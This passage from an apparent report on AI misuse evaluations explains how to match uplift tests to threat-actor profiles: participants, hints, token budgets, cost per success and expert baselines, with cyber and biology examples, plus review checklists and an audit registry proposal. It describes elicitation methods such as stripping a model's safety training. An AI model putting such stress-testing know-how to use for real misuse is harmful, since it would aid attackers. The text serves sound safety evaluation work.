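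Comparing the columns can't reveal a pathway that nobody thought of, since every mark belongs to a step on the list. To look for missing pathways, evaluators can set aside part of the budget for an open-ended trial, in which participants receive a harmless version of the actor's goal and choose their own route. If someone given the mock fraud finds a way to get paid without ever holding a conversation, the table needs a new pathway, because the existing marks don't cover those steps.

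## Designing and reviewing an evaluation that matches the actor

After choosing which steps to test, evaluators have to decide who takes part, what those people start with and when the test stops. The actor's row should settle each of these. If it doesn't, the evaluators have to make an assumption, which they should add to the row before the test begins.

### From cells to design choices

The table below describes the dismissed hospital administrator again, this time with an account that the hospital forgot to close. The details are invented.

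| Cell | Design choice | For the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Role and skill | Participants | People who run computer systems for a living, not security testers |
| Difference between the capability columns | Tasks | Reaching systems outside his old department |
| Knowledge of the target | Hints | A plan of the practice network |
| Access to the target | Starting point | Logged in to one department |
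| Access to AI | Version of the model | Public chat app with safeguards |
| Skill with AI | Elicitation effort | Ordinary requests, no custom software |
| Motivation | What counts as success; number of attempts | Disrupting this one hospital; unlimited attempts |
| Money | Spending limit | $500 |
| Time | Session length | Evenings for four weeks |
| Helpers | Team size | One person per attempt |
| Capability without AI | Control group's tools | Internet search and last year's chat app |

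Hints keep participants from failing at something the actor could do without help. Zhang suggests preparing parts of the task that match what the actor already knows. Both groups should get the same hints, or the comparison will measure the hints as well as the model. Evaluators also have to keep the hints from providing the help they want to measure. In the digital biology study, for example, giving everyone the key research paper may have removed most of AI's advantage.

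What the actor already knows also affects which tasks are worth testing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary official who worries that software developers at power plants or similar sites could use AI to attack those sites. These developers can already program and know their workplace, so testing the model on programming or researching the target would reveal little. Gekker and colleagues test whether the model helps the developers move between machines inside the network. They set the danger level at a 10% success rate, and advise evaluators to agree on such a figure at the design stage, because disputes do much more damage once the results are in.

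The practice environment should contain what the actor could use. Evaluators often disconnect it from the internet for safety, although most real attackers are online. They can partly compensate by supplying saved copies of public web pages, and they should report any remaining difference.

Time limits should account for participants being new to the environment. If someone spends two hours of a six-hour session learning how the practice network works, only four hours remain for the task. Zhang recommends allowing for this warm-up. To represent an actor with months to work, evaluators can give participants the finished results of early steps and test only the later ones. Evaluators should also record when each success happens. If people are still succeeding in the last few hours, an actor with more time would probably do better than the result suggests.

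One person in a single session is a poor substitute for a group. Zhang proposes several sessions in which participants divide the work, as members of the group would.

### How much to spend on a test

An automated test usually limits how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and Irregular raised their limits far above the usual level. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, and newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones.

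Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On those figures, each doubling adds about 5.4 points, so a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would find a success rate of about 17.5%. A company that had set its danger level at 20% would consider the model safe enough, even though the model would go well past that level with a larger budget.

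When an evaluation's token limit is low, the first successes it misses are on the hardest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July 2026, found that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. One simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 14 hours. If the success rate is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

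An actor's small budget doesn't justify a low token limit, because attempts cost little. In the March tests, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An actor with $1,000, the top of Zhang's lowest financial tier, could afford about 100 average attempts. A thorough test costs the evaluator much more because it needs many tasks and repeats. At the same average price, ten attempts at each of 80 tasks would cost about $8,000 per model.

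Lack of skill is a better reason for a low limit. AISI used software that condensed the record of earlier work so that the model could keep going, and AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from this software. The administrator with a chat app may not have similar software. Evaluators can run the model with a high limit and record when each success occurs, which gives the success rate at every lower limit. They can then use the rate at the limit that fits each actor, provided the actor could use the same software.

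The same money can pay for one long attempt or several short ones. Suppose $60 buys either one long attempt with a 40% chance of success or six short, independent attempts with a 10% chance each. The six short attempts give a 47% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁶), so an extortionist would prefer them. A state's operator might choose the long attempt because each additional intrusion gives the defenders another chance to notice.

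Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, $1 attempts succeed 1% of the time, so each success costs $100 on average. Attempts that cost $10 succeed 20% of the time, or $50 per success, and attempts that cost $50 succeed 25% of the time, or $200 per success. The $10 attempts are the best value for a criminal with many possible victims, but someone who cares about one target might pay $50 per attempt to raise the chance of success from 20% to 25%.

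Larger token budgets don't help on every task. On a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most when the model can check its own work, for example by running a program, so they may help less with a biological plan whose mistakes only show up in a laboratory. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers up to 12 models and seven sets of tests, found that letting a model submit another answer helped in most areas. An evaluator should allow another answer only if the actor would find out that the earlier one was wrong.

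### Two profiles that need different tests

Zhang's two sample actors might both count as "moderately capable". The radicalised researcher is a trained microbiologist who works alone and has a university laboratory and several months, but little money. The criminal group has five members who want money within a week. They have moderate funds, attack tools they bought and infrastructure they rent, but they know little about particular targets.

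The researcher already has much of the knowledge a model could offer, so Zhang expects her to gain more from help with planning and logistics. He suggests recruiting participants with doctorates or postdoctoral experience instead of second-year undergraduates, and giving them planning tasks with an AI agent. For the criminals, he would run several sessions in quick succession and measure whether the model speeds up research on targets and reduces the expertise that particular attacks require.

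If evaluators tested the researcher's stand-ins on factual knowledge, both groups would probably do well, and the evaluators might conclude that the model doesn't help her. Giving the criminals' stand-ins a month-long planning exercise would measure patience, which the criminals don't have.

Zhang's postdoctoral participants may be too skilled to represent the researcher. He rates her as able to plan an approach, one tier below people who carry out the work and solve problems alone, as many postdocs do every day. If the participants need less help than she does, the test could miss a real gain from AI, so doctoral students might represent her better.

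### Why two people should fill in each row

Besides the two questionable ratings already mentioned, the group's rating for skill with AI seems too high for its description. Correcting any of the three would change the test.

| Actor and attribute | Description | Zhang's tier | Tier that seems to fit | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's skill with AI | Little experience beyond basic consumer products | 2: runs a model independently | 1: prompts existing services | A public app that may refuse, instead of a model on her own machine |
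| Group's skill with AI | "Intermediate" | 3: builds tools around models | 2, which has the label "Intermediate" | Models used as they come, instead of custom workflows |
| Group's infrastructure | Rented | 3: purpose-built and under the actor's control | 1 or 2 | Machines whose owner can switch them off |

The researcher's rating could reverse the result of her test. Evaluators would give participants an open-weight model with its safety training removed if she is rated at the second tier, but a public app that might refuse every request that matters if she is rated at the first. Zhang may have reasonably assumed that she could learn to run a model during her months of preparation, but he doesn't explain the rating.

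The group's infrastructure is harder to classify because careful readers could justify any of three tiers. Zhang lists commercially available computing power under the first tier and an intermediary's equipment under the second, but gives this group the third.

A second person would probably have noticed these problems. Both people should work from the same description and evidence, and each should write down a tier and a reason before seeing the other's answer. Someone who sees "tier 3" first will tend to look for reasons to accept it.

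When two people assign a group to different tiers, they should rewrite its description until it supports only one tier. They shouldn't average their answers. If one chooses tier 1 because the group rents ordinary machines and the other chooses tier 3 because it has its own servers, tier 2 describes a group that neither had in mind. If the evidence can't settle the question, they can enter a range, or split the row if the two answers lead to different tests.

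Two AI researchers may agree on a wrong rating because they share the same mistaken picture of a criminal. A better pair is an AI researcher and someone who knows the kind of harm being evaluated, such as a fraud investigator or a microbiologist.

### Finding people to stand in for the actor

Evaluators can't recruit a radicalised microbiologist, so they look for harmless people who resemble her in the ways that affect the result. RAND's *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that the meaning of a result depends on design choices that evaluators often leave unstated. According to Zhang, RAND's lessons include specifying participants' level and field of expertise and the resources they can use. Very small differences in expertise or resources can have large and unexpected effects on performance.

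"PhD in biology", for example, specifies a level of education but only a broad field. An ecologist and a virologist both qualify, but the ecologist may never have handled a virus. Differences in resources cause a similar problem. If one laboratory provides a ready-made kit and another has participants prepare the same materials themselves, the two trials will produce different baselines for the same people.

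*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to find suitable experts. The benchmark tests AI agents on three biology tasks that involve programming, such as writing instructions for a laboratory robot. The people recruited for comparison had a biology doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of relevant laboratory work and two years of programming. Each person had up to five hours per task and received $200 for finishing it.

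The experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks, and every AI model did better than the typical expert. But only 9 to 13 people completed each task, and their scores varied widely. Liu and colleagues think the scores may understate what experts can do, because some participants made programming errors in work that biologists would normally do by hand or with specialised software. They also suspect that early feedback would have helped participants use their time better.

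According to the paper, nobody agrees on who counts as an expert, and a different group would have scored differently. An actor table should therefore attribute the 33% score to people with those qualifications, working in code without AI for up to five hours, rather than to "experts". Evaluators need a new baseline for an actor who would use ordinary design software.

Motivation is also difficult to imitate. Liu and colleagues paid participants for reasonable effort, whereas a criminal earns nothing from an attack that fails. Evaluators can add a bonus for success, although no bonus will reproduce years of ideological commitment. To match skill, evaluators could give candidates a short practical test without AI before the trial and choose those who match the actor's baseline entry, instead of relying on their CVs.

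### A review list

A reviewer can find many faults by comparing the table, the description of the test and the conclusion.

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Implausibly weak novice | The baseline is near zero for a step that beginners completed in a trial | Use the trial's figure or run a new control group |
| Missing expert row | All participants are beginners, but the conclusion covers attackers in general | Add experts or narrow the conclusion |
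| Unstated comparator | The report gives an uplift without naming the control group's tools | Name the tools and their date |
| Result for an untested actor | The conclusion and the list of participants describe different people | Narrow the conclusion or test the right people |
| Outdated row | The actor can now get better tools, or nearly every model passes the task | Repeat the test with current tools and harder tasks |
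| Budget below the actor's | Success was still rising when the test stopped | Raise the limit or report a lower bound |

If an actor table understates what a novice can do without AI, almost any help from the model looks like a large gain, which makes the model look dangerous. METR writes that novices' ability in the laboratory was a major point of disagreement until the 2025 trial measured it. More than half of the participants without AI grew cells, so a row that lists a similar beginner as unable to do this in eight weeks needs a good explanation. Reviewers should also check whether the table overstates novices' ability, since experts had expected more of them to finish the whole sequence than did.

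In *ABC-Bench*, Liu and colleagues write that their results suggest AI agents are lowering the expertise needed for misuse. That is plausible, but they tested agents working alone and experts working without AI, not novices using agents. In the digital biology study, novices using a model often did worse than the model alone, so the agents' scores can't be used to fill in a novice's row.

Old tasks can make a row outdated even when its description of the actor is still correct. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks no longer reveal anything about what new models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. Evaluators updating a row also can't assume that a newer model does better on every task, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10%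 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

An evaluation can have several faults at once. Suppose a company reports that its model "gives attackers no meaningful help" after 12 computing students spent an afternoon on a practice network. Six could use the model, and none of the 12 succeeded. The company tested no experts, didn't say what the other six were allowed to use, and drew a conclusion about attackers from students. Even for students like these, zero successes out of six is consistent with a true success rate as high as 39%. The company could say only that it didn't see the model help six students in one afternoon.

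### Fixing profiles in advance and checking them

Zhang proposes a way to check that companies set their actor profiles before testing. Each company would describe its actors in its safety policy, using all six of his attributes. The company would then explain, in the report that accompanies each new model, how its evaluations took those attributes into account.

An independent body would audit the policy whenever the descriptions changed, and the evaluations whenever the company released a major model. It could also keep a public registry of profiles and results, organised by tier, so readers could see which kinds of actor no evaluation had covered. Zhang compares the audits to those for ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, and the registry to one where economists record their trials in advance.

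This is one untested proposal from a master's project. It would make it harder to change the actor after seeing the result, but an auditor who only checks a test against its profile can't tell whether the profile was sensible. A company could register only an unskilled beginner, test for that beginner faithfully and pass. The registry would show that stronger actors were missing, but the proposal wouldn't require the company to add them.

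Each profile needs a review date. Zhang argues that his system needs no regular renewal because every policy change or major release triggers an audit. These audits keep the company's documents consistent with its tests, but a competitor could release a strong open-weight model that makes every baseline in the registry obsolete without triggering one. Each profile also needs entries for motivation, access to AI and the comparator, which the six attributes leave out. Companies should be able to correct a registered profile, provided the original stays visible beside the dated correction.

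Zhang would remove some sensitive details from the registry to avoid helping attackers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a more developed approach in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that they wrote after consulting 23 experts. A company can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that organisation's statement. Under the standard, companies should also report how they recruited people for comparison, what result would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered that in advance.

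The standard covers how clearly a company reports a test, not how good the test was. For an actor table, the company can usually publish the participants' training, the time limit, the budget and the comparator, because they reveal little about how to cause harm. It may need to protect the task materials, the hints and the exact step at which participants failed. Liu and colleagues similarly published their experts' qualifications, pay and time limits but withheld the instructions for their most sensitive task.

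Readers then have to trust whoever saw the withheld details, and a statement that an institute "reviewed the evaluation" gives them little reason to. The institute should at least confirm that the participants and tasks matched the registered actor, and say whether the withheld details support the company's conclusion.
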